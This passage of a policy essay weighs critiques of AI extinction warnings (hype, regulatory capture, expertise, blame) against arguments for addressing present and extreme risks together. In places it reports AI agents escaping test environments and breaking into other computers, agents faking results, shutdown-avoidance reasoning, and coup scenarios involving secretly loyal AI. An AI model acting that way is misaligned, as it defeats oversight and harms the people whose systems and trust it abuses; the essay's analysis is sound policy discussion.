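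*Nature* made the charges about advertising and expertise in a June 2023 editorial, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete for AI, which brings the companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion of risks and rules. Price's reply that even an improbable catastrophe can deserve attention doesn't answer either charge, because both concern who benefits from the warnings, not whether the warnings are true.

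Gebru has made this case most forcefully. She co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it produces fluent text without understanding it. In autumn 2026 she gave a series of interviews. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she said that the heads of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said their warnings carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

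### Danger as advertising

O'Sullivan makes the financial version of the charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in *Noema*. Investors normally ask when a company will make a steady profit, but that question can seem irrelevant if the company is building the last invention humanity will ever need. O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Richard Seymour makes the charge too, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), though he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. A person who warns that a chatbot's successors could defeat humanity is also telling investors that those successors will be extraordinarily capable.

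Defenders of the warnings reply that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, which suggests that danger does not help sell them. In 1954 American cigarette makers ran advertisements in hundreds of newspapers to dispute the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Exxon publicly cast doubt on climate science while its own scientists were predicting global warming quite accurately.

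The comparison is weaker than it looks, because cancer has nothing to do with what a smoker wants from a cigarette. Buyers want AI that can plan, write code and solve problems, and those same abilities would make a rogue system dangerous. Extinction and present-day harms also differ in what they cost a company. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this point in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. They argue that the prospect of extinction threatens no one's returns, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter. A biased hiring tool, by contrast, can lead to a lawsuit next year.

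Their argument leaves out a serious risk to investors. Extinction warnings strong enough to impress investors may also frighten a government into stopping companies from training larger models. Investors could then lose money even if no extinction ever occurred.

Nobody has shown that investors pay more for a company because its staff fear extinction. Microsoft could have wanted OpenAI's products for ordinary commercial reasons. Gebru told Duran that the companies had been intensifying their extinction rhetoric as they prepared to sell shares to the public and sought defence contracts, and were now using it as an excuse not to sell the shares. She may be right about both, but if the theory fits both a share sale and a postponement, neither is much evidence for it.

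There is better evidence that fear of extinction helped to create these companies. Seymour, drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, recounts how Elon Musk and other early investors in OpenAI invoked the danger. They founded it in 2015 partly to compete with DeepMind, which Google had bought. The reasoning, then and later at Anthropic, was that conscientious people should build the technology before someone worse did. That argument can attract donors and talented researchers even if it doesn't attract paying customers.

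The companies are sometimes reticent about catastrophic risk, which is odd if they use it as advertising. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports on a New York City Council hearing in October at which former AI researchers gave the warning in the title. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a figure on the worst-case risk. A company worried about legal liability, as tobacco companies were, would want to answer the same way.

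Gebru also argues that hype is a cause of harm as well as a distraction. In an October interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, reprinted in 东方财富网's *“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), she was asked about the false report on the Chinese ship. She said that stories about a "machine god" persuade people to trust chatbots with life-and-death decisions. Nobody has reported why the analyst trusted the chatbot, so the link is a guess in this case. It's a reasonable guess in general, since people are less likely to check the work of something they think is smarter than they are.

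### Who counts as an expert

Company insiders are often at the centre of the debate. On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Google and Nvidia joined President Trump at the White House as he announced voluntary safety standards, and signed the standards their own companies would have to meet.

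O'Sullivan argues that extinction talk makes such scenes look natural. Executives appear as humanity's reluctant guardians, who alone understand what they are building, and public deliberation seems like a luxury. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe how political questions, such as where a data centre gets its water and power or how a company treats its workers, are left to engineers once the main danger is seen as a technical failure.

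Money has helped spread the technical view. Loi and his co-authors trace much of it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to both, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022 one of its fellowships placed an adviser in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This gave the movement a chance to exert influence, though Loi and his co-authors do not identify a decision that the placement changed. Because the money came from a foundation, this example concerns a well-funded movement more than the AI companies' profits.

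Gebru doubts that METR, which wants independent investigations of AI incidents, is itself independent. She told The Paper that its funders include effective altruists such as Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round, and that evaluators and developers move in the same social circles. She would prefer that experienced cybersecurity specialists audit the companies. Shared funders are a good reason to want other auditors as well, but METR has hardly protected the companies, since it has documented dozens of incidents that embarrass them.

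In their AlgorithmWatch paper, Loi and his co-authors also explain how a technical view can pass for a neutral one. Almost everyone opposes human extinction, so making its prevention the top priority seems politically neutral. Disputed questions, such as who should bear the costs of automation, then get less attention without anyone having argued that they matter less. Loi and his co-authors blame calculations that count a practically infinite number of future people, but work to prevent extinction can come out ahead even if only people now alive count. Their stronger argument is that violations of people's rights cannot be counted in a sum of deaths.

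In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, ethicists who work mostly on medicine and health, complain that catastrophe "sells too well" and that a biased algorithm looks trivial next to annihilation. They would start with inequality between and within countries, including global gaps in wealth and the power that a few technology giants have accumulated. They also want the communities that suffer the harm to help choose the remedies. On this view, Kenyan moderators should have a say in how companies train a model, as well as a right to see their own contracts.

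This demand doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. If Hubinger's estimate is right, a few thousand people, mostly in California, are exposing everyone in Kenya to a grave risk without asking them. Jecker and her colleagues oppose the extinction framing, but someone who accepts it has at least as much reason as they do to object to how few people make the decisions.

Some critics think insiders have also narrowed the options. Gebru says that people who call for slowing AI down assume it can develop in only one way, with companies building ever larger models in ever larger data centres, and that the public can choose only the speed. She wants small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. O'Sullivan points to Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand and the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, which treat data about Indigenous peoples as something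 those peoples govern collectively. Such projects show that other kinds of AI are possible, but they would not make the largest models safer while others keep building them.

### Warnings from outside and from people who leave

Ball writes that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. O'Sullivan's own history counts against this, because it traces the story back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. Even Bostrom's book came out the year before OpenAI was founded. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warn of extinction, are university professors, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

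People who resign often lose money by doing so, too. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. Both men were willing to lose money, so it is hard to see either as promoting his former employer.

These examples weaken the charge about motives more than the charge about expertise. Hinton, Bengio, Coxon and Kokotajlo all come from AI research, and none of them is a sociologist or a trade unionist. In a second article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. More usefully, Marcus argues that Coxon can testify to what people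 at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because he worked with them, but that some of his other claims fall outside his expertise.

Gebru told The Paper that she gives no credence to anyone coming out of these companies until they publish their evidence, with the data and code, so that other scientists can test it. That standard is sensible for a forecast but too strict for an account of events inside a company, where an employee may be the only witness. Applied evenly, it would also discredit content moderators who describe their working conditions, and Gebru's own account of Google.

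A bad motive does not make a warning false. A company that sells smoke alarms gains when people fear fire, but fire is still dangerous. Motives matter when a listener has to take somebody's word. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, so it is fair to ask what might have influenced it. Readers don't have to take anyone's word for the argument that nearly any goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown, because they can examine the steps themselves. Outsiders can check some of METR's record of incidents but must trust METR for the rest.

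### Blaming the machine

Gebru was already making the charge about blame when she told Fortune (2023) that the fear of machines thinking for themselves attributes agency to a tool instead of to the people building it. She put it best in a September 2026 interview with *WIRED*, from which Moskovitz (2026) posted a passage. When a bridge collapses, she said, people ask who built it so badly, not why the bridge decided to collapse.

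Her reading of the Hugging Face break-in follows from this. OpenAI trained models to exploit security flaws, then tested whether they could, and they did. The company had failed to isolate the test properly. She told The Paper that it is absurd to call this an escape by a superpowerful AI. Luccioni and LaCroix agree, arguing that words like "rogue" and "agentic" made a corporate security failure look like a quirk of the software's behaviour. They say ordinary rules on negligence and product safety could have dealt with it.

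Seymour adds a philosophical objection in Jacobin, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers can use "goals" as shorthand for regular patterns in the model's output, but they are wrong to treat these goals as causes that produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

The bridge analogy works for responsibility but less well for engineering. Investigators ask how a bridge failed, down to the bolt, because they need the answer to decide whether the designer, the builder or the inspector was at fault. Anthropic's rerun of the Mythos 5 incident was an inquiry of this kind. Anthropic found that the model had been reckless, and because it had trained the model, the finding adds to its responsibility. Whether the model "really" had a goal doesn't change that, and it makes no difference to the owner of the computer the model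 broke into. In its account of what its agents did, OpenAI also admitted its own lapse in monitoring.

At least one company has tried the defence Gebru fears. A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. When he sought his money back, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay. The case supports Gebru's view that existing law can hold companies liable, but it also suggests that companies don't need a story about extinction to blame their software.

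### Two meanings of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape, to their own advantage, the rules meant to restrain them. Critics of extinction talk use the term for two strategies that would lead companies to lobby in opposite directions.

One strategy is for companies to seek strict rules. Luccioni and LaCroix warn that licences, computing-power thresholds and expensive compliance procedures may favour established developers over small firms and open-source projects. Suspicion of this strategy took hold in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most capable models.

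In the other, companies want rules too weak to matter. This is what Gebru means by capture. She told The Paper that the signing at the White House looked to her like a performance. She hears the alarming talk as a message to the government that rivals must not get this technology first and that regulation must not stand in the way. The result is self-regulation, though the United States already has laws it could use to hold the companies to account.

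Opponents of regulation have also adopted the charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Gebru wants binding law and Sacks wanted less of it, so it is hard to tell from the charge alone what a speaker thinks governments should do.

### Where the money went

If talk of extinction served the AI industry by producing rules that shut out rivals, the industry should have backed the safety laws it inspired. The three important tests of this prediction have all been in American states.

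| Bill | Main supporters | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and other advocacy groups; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Advocacy groups, including Encode; Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Signed |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Safety advocates | Andreessen Horowitz and technology trade groups | Signed after the governor weakened it |

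SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI had asked for licensing the year before, but argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign it, most of them from companies that opposed the bill or had not endorsed it.

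That letter shows a weakness in the claim that "the industry" warns of extinction for gain. The people who give the warnings are often not the people who pay the lobbyists, even within one company. For example, a researcher may support a law that the company's head of policy is trying to stop.

SB 53 required less of developers, mainly that they publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it met milder opposition. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI urged the governor to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following federal or European commitments. Both companies welcomed the final version of New York's RAISE Act but still wanted a federal law.

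The fight over the RAISE Act then moved into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a network of *super PACs*, political groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. It campaigns for a single light federal standard in place of state laws, and its main early backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who favour safety rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to that side in February 2026.

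The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to campaign records analysed in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act and who lost in June. The records are incomplete because Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

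Industry-backed candidates did poorly in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI groups had backed were defeated. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the two industries' results and found that they had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners. Much of that was probably cryptocurrency money, since only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The defeats show that the AI industry could not buy the result it wanted. But its largest network was spending to get fewer binding rules, and that aim matters more to the question of capture than the losses do.

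Anthropic is the exception, and the charge about licensing is somewhat persuasive in its case. It already publishes safety plans and tests its models, so a law requiring these things would require little extra work from it and would oblige its competitors to catch up. But the laws place their main duties on the largest developers and mostly spare start-ups, so the competitors most affected would be OpenAI, Google and Meta, and small firms would face little barrier. The worry is more serious for companies that release models for anyone to download, since they cannot control what users do next, though the best known of these in the American debate was Meta, itself a large developer.

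Gebru's version of capture fits the spending much better than the licensing version. Most of the industry's political money has gone toward preventing or weakening binding laws, and the White House standards are voluntary. But extinction warnings are an unlikely way to avoid binding laws. Companies in most industries would like to regulate themselves, yet they rarely argue for it by warning that their products could kill everyone. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act existed largely because people had taken such warnings seriously, and the companies then had to spend millions fighting both bills.

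So the charge about licensing fails for most of the industry, and the one about advertising is plausible but unproven. The charge about blame is valid as a warning about a defence that companies will try whether or not there is a rogue AI to blame. The charge about expertise is the strongest, because the companies have kept their authority on safety despite lobbying against safety laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and two years later its president was at the White House to sign the safety standards.

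## The case for treating present and extreme risks together

Lennard and Gebru want governments to deal with the harm AI already does, while Barnett and Scher want them to halt the most advanced development before it kills everyone. Some writers reject this choice. The more cautious argue that both problems require much the same institutions. Others argue that harm to workers and the concentration of power could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe, so anyone who fears extinction already has a reason to care about them.

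### Early attempts at a truce

This dispute predates ChatGPT. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described AI experts as split into "presentist" and "futurist" factions. He thought this was the wrong dispute and proposed a different division, between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Those worried about biased software and those worried about superintelligence would then be on the same side.

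Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people who worry about the distant future should care about current policy, because early decisions limit later choices. They add that people who work on immediate problems can use long-range forecasts to prepare. For example, armed forces already have to decide whether analysts must check AI-written reports against their sources. An army that gets used to skipping the check may find the habit hard to break when its models are advising on nuclear weapons.

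Price adds that a joint approach would use limited time and money more efficiently than separate groups of specialists would, and he cites a similar argument by Sætra and Danaher (2023). An agency that inspects models for bias needs access to them, staff who understand them and the power to demand changes, and it would need the same things to look for dangerous abilities. Its staff would still have to decide what to inspect first, but that is a smaller question than whether to have an agency at all.

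The two camps can cooperate without settling their differences. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a moderators' union and a researcher who fears superintelligence might both want a law that protects whistleblowers. This approach works only where both sides want the same rule.

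### How present harms could add up to a collapse

These early arguments treat present and extreme risks as separate problems with overlapping solutions. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present risks could also lead to extreme ones. A *decisive* risk is the familiar kind, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence causes extinction or permanent decline. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

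Her worked example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Personalised propaganda and faked evidence have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Governments monitor their citizens, who trust them less and censor themselves more. Homes are full of connected devices that criminals can hijack.

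Society is still functioning when an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable because of automated trading, crash. People riot, and old disinformation deepens the divisions between them. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a common response, and some regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Civilisation might have survived any one of these events, but it collapses under all of them together.

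Connections between harms can make collapse much more likely. Suppose that society collapses only if five things go wrong, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. If the first failure raises the chance of each of the other four to 80%, the combined chance is about 20% (0.5 × 0.8⁴). A regulator who studied each harm separately would miss most of the danger. In this simplified case, preventing any one of the five would prevent the collapse, so even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on present harms.

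One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but not that the damage is permanent, since most economies recovered. Her scenario also relies on an attack of extraordinary scale, so it does not show that the harms of the 2020s would be enough by themselves. She concludes that nothing makes the accumulative route inherently less plausible than the decisive one. That is a fair reason to study it, but it does not show how likely either route is.

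Kasirzadeh recommends two tiers of governance. Separate bodies would monitor each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI development.

### When states and firms stop needing people

Society visibly breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe during which the economy might boom. The paper starts from the idea that markets and governments serve people tolerably well partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century.

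Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost all work. A firm that keeps its staff loses business to one that replaces them, so most firms replace them. Employers who expect this stop training people, which makes them easier to replace. As wages fall, producers have less reason to cater to ordinary customers, and strikes become less effective. The state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits. As it automates policing and weapons, it has fewer human staff who might refuse an order. AI companies use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which brings them more wealth.

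People could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. This argument extends the labour critique from one workplace to a whole society. At first people might be richer than ever but have less say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems use the same resources more profitably. The researchers count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people survive it.

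Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would shift the burden to the state. Citizens would depend on the government instead of funding it, so it would have less need to listen to them. Other measures, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions or restricting what AI systems may own, cost money, so firms have a reason to evade them. A country that adopted them alone might fall behind. The researchers expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps and say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

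They cite states that live on oil revenue as evidence that governments listen less to their citizens when they need them less. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can apparently survive a windfall. But Norway still relies on its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the police, so it does not show what happens when a state needs none of that.

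The argument also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled at a level where it could do half of most jobs, employers would still need people for the other half, and people would keep some leverage. Employment data so far show that hiring of young people has declined in some occupations, which is far short of an end to paid work.

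Still, if the argument is even partly right, some of the most important work on existential risk has little to do with training models and is closer to employment policy than to alignment research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could displace people from paid jobs until they cannot afford necessities. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to deal with how society adopts AI and whether it meets people's basic needs.

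### Coups without soldiers

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a few people, or even one, might use advanced AI to seize power deliberately. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems that tests fail to detect. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

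In one of the report's scenarios, a chief executive replaces the staff of an AI company with obedient AI researchers and tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation builds the one after it. Eventually the army buys robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. The robots would not need to make up most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

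Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because developers could align a system with one person instead of the public. The danger depends on AI far more capable than today's, and on armies deploying it without adequate safeguards. Forethought expects armies to be cautious but thinks competition could rush them.

If a coup did happen, strikes and civil disobedience might fail because the new rulers could replace the strikers. As in *Gradual Disempowerment*, others' need for people's work protects their freedom as well as their income. Forethought's remedies are mostly technical and institutional, including audits for hidden loyalties, security measures that bind a company's own executives, and several suppliers for military AI. Forethought also advises against a single central AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, but people who fear loss of control may well think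 it is necessary.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from the opposite position but also support addressing present and extreme risks together. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet and may transform society, but over decades. After a method is invented, someone must build products with it, and organisations must change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That figure predates the wide use of AI agents at work, so it is weak evidence about the current pace of adoption.

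Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, not with people working unaided. They predict, for example, that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people. They also distinguish a system's capabilities from its power. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely and want to prevent dangerous systems from gaining power. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and making it stop safely when something goes wrong.

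The 2026 break-ins only partly support this view. Better isolation might have stopped Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's models got out of an environment the company had tested. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes the claims about slow adoption and speed limits on progress. It also argues that control is not enough without alignment.

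The practical recommendation is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan develop this idea and contrast it with *nonproliferation*, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, but defenders used them too, and they became standard security tools. Similarly, better screening of orders to DNA laboratories would hinder someone making a poison whether or not AI supplied the recipe. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, which one cheaper training method could break.

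These examples mostly concern misuse. Resilience helps less if the attacker is an AI that keeps searching for remaining weaknesses. The essays also offer workers less than their attention to ordinary harms might suggest. In slides on the same thesis for the World Bank, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion", but faster diffusion may put clerks out of work. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the case against drastic regulation does not extend to laws on present harms such as labour displacement. Someone could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's views on superintelligence and still want strong protection for workers.

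### Seven policies compared

If present and extreme risks call for the same measures, we should be able to see that in specific policies. One policy discussed below, licensing by computing power, would require permission to train any model with more than a set amount of computation. Another concerns a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run or alter the model.

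| Policy | Value against present harms | Value against extreme risks | Where the aims conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns of bias, injury and error | Gives early warning of escapes and deception | Which incidents companies must report |
| Liability | Compensates victims and deters carelessness | Deters carelessness, but nobody can sue after extinction | Little, though many harms to workers break no law |
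| Independent audits | Can find bias and unsafe working practices | Can find dangerous abilities and hidden loyalties | What auditors spend their time on |
| Licensing by computing power | Low, because small models can do serious harm | Lets a government stop or delay the riskiest training | Cost to small firms; power given to officials |
| Open model weights | Reduce dependence on a few companies | Spread power, but nobody can recall a dangerous model | Direct conflict over whether to publish |
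| Development pause | Delays more capable replacements for workers | Buys time for safety research and new rules | Delayed benefits; risk that work moves abroad |
| Worker bargaining rights | Improve pay and limit monitoring and dismissals | Help people keep influence and the ability to refuse | Extra costs may encourage automation |

The first three policies come closest to an incompletely theorised agreement. Kapoor and Narayanan say that transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers already have support both from people who consider AI a normal technology and from people who don't, although the federal government has done little about any of them. But the agreement could be shallow. If a law defines an incident as a model escaping its developer's control, a moderator's breakdown caused by software won't count. A company that replaces its junior staff may owe them nothing,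 even if it is easy to sue over a faulty product. People who care about workers could win all three policies and find that they help workers very little.

The conflict is sharper over licensing, because a threshold designed for the largest models would probably miss both the drone that attacked a Ukrainian filling station and the software that times moderators. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect licensing to lead to ever stronger controls, because rivals can match the best models within months. They compare it to the American government's abandoned attempt to restrict encryption, a technology that later made online banking possible. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a licensing scheme could also be open to challenge under the First and Fourteenth Amendments and administrative law. Scher does not oppose regulation in general, and also co-wrote the proposal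 for a worldwide halt.

No compromise on open weights fully satisfies everyone. Hazra and colleagues want more open models so that a few firms do not dominate AI. Forethought wants to share advanced capabilities among several independent organisations, which would spread power without giving every criminal access. A small firm outside that group would still depend on one of its members. Kapoor and Narayanan think keeping weights secret gains a few months at best. They accept that extra time can help defenders prepare, so the disagreement is partly about whether hospitals and power companies would use those months well.

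A pause would help workers only a little, because it would delay the next generation of AI but employers could still install the tools already on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a pause would give people time to protect their influence while employers and governments still need them.

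Plans to prevent extinction rarely include bargaining rights, but the argument about gradual disempowerment makes them important. A union could insist that people keep making certain decisions, and staff with secure contracts are better able to refuse an illegal order. But a union's strength comes from the employer's need for its members, so even a legally guaranteed right to negotiate is worth little once AI can do all the work. Bargaining can therefore protect people's influence only if they use it early.

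### Workers as a means to an end

Critics object that these arguments include workers only as a step towards a catastrophe that matters to someone else. The papers give some grounds for this objection. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social harm has existential implications and limits her scenario to harms that could affect whole systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe today's economies and governments as "fairly aligned" with what people want, a description that Kenyan moderators who say they lost their jobs for organising might dispute. They add in a footnote that they will not argue about whether these systems are just.

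A propaganda campaign that slightly reduces trust in elections across a continent could contribute to a collapse. A moderator in Nairobi may be unable to sleep after months of watching killings, but her injury almost certainly could not contribute to one. A regulator who ranked harms by their contribution to collapse would therefore rank her injury below the campaign, however badly she suffered.

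Supporters of a joint approach can reply that a second reason to help people does not cancel the first. A doctor may treat an infection both because the patient is ill and because it could spread. Kasirzadeh wants more study of how social harms combine, not less concern for harms that stay small, and setting justice aside in a footnote does not deny its importance. This answers the accusation that the writers do not care about workers, but less well when money is short, because a hospital with too few beds may admit only contagious patients. A joint approach will protect the moderator only if it includes duties that do not depend on the fate of civilisation, such as the rights that Loi and his co-authors say cannot be counted in a sum of deaths.

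### The alliances of 2026

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (2026) reported on 3 September that two leading American progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would respond to the fear of superintelligence with a bill to stop development of AI that people cannot control. The summer's incidents had prompted the bill, and Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

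Sanders and Casar presented their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also work with the State Department towards an international ban.

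The bill also prohibits "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions. The scope of this ban would depend heavily on how officials interpret the list. A narrow definition of deception might cover almost nothing, but METR has already documented agents faking their results, so a broad one might include models now on sale.

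The left-wing case for stopping does not depend on trusting the companies' forecasts. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the core of this case in its title. The magazine holds that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have such power over the future. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a similar argument from the bill's supporters, that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own rules. Gebru is also hostile to those executives but regards their talk of superintelligence as marketing. Sanders takes them at their word and concludes that people who admit they are losing control should not be building anything more advanced.

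Some of the companies' own employees joined him. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, saying the current path will most likely end in existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also backed the bill. Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that his group preferred "a more measured approach". President Trump had told the United Nations the day before that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

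The provisions that Roll Call and Cappelletti describe concern the safety of models, not wages, hiring or surveillance at work. The two causes can both support the bill because it leaves most of the safety rules to the new department. Once the department began writing those rules, the supporters would have to decide what a company must prove before it could resume development. Scholz would presumably want proof that people can control the system. A union would also want to know whose jobs the system will take, and a company could prove that people can control its system without answering that question.

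## Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Bernie Sanders, who has campaigned on wages for decades, proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. A critic might see this as evidence that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, though Sanders may just have added a new concern to his existing ones. Researchers have tested the critic's claim in experiments, and pollsters have collected relevant answers. Most of the evidence goes against the claim, but one experimental result supports it, and none of the tests measured the effect of a warning that dominates the news for months.

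### Four alleged effects

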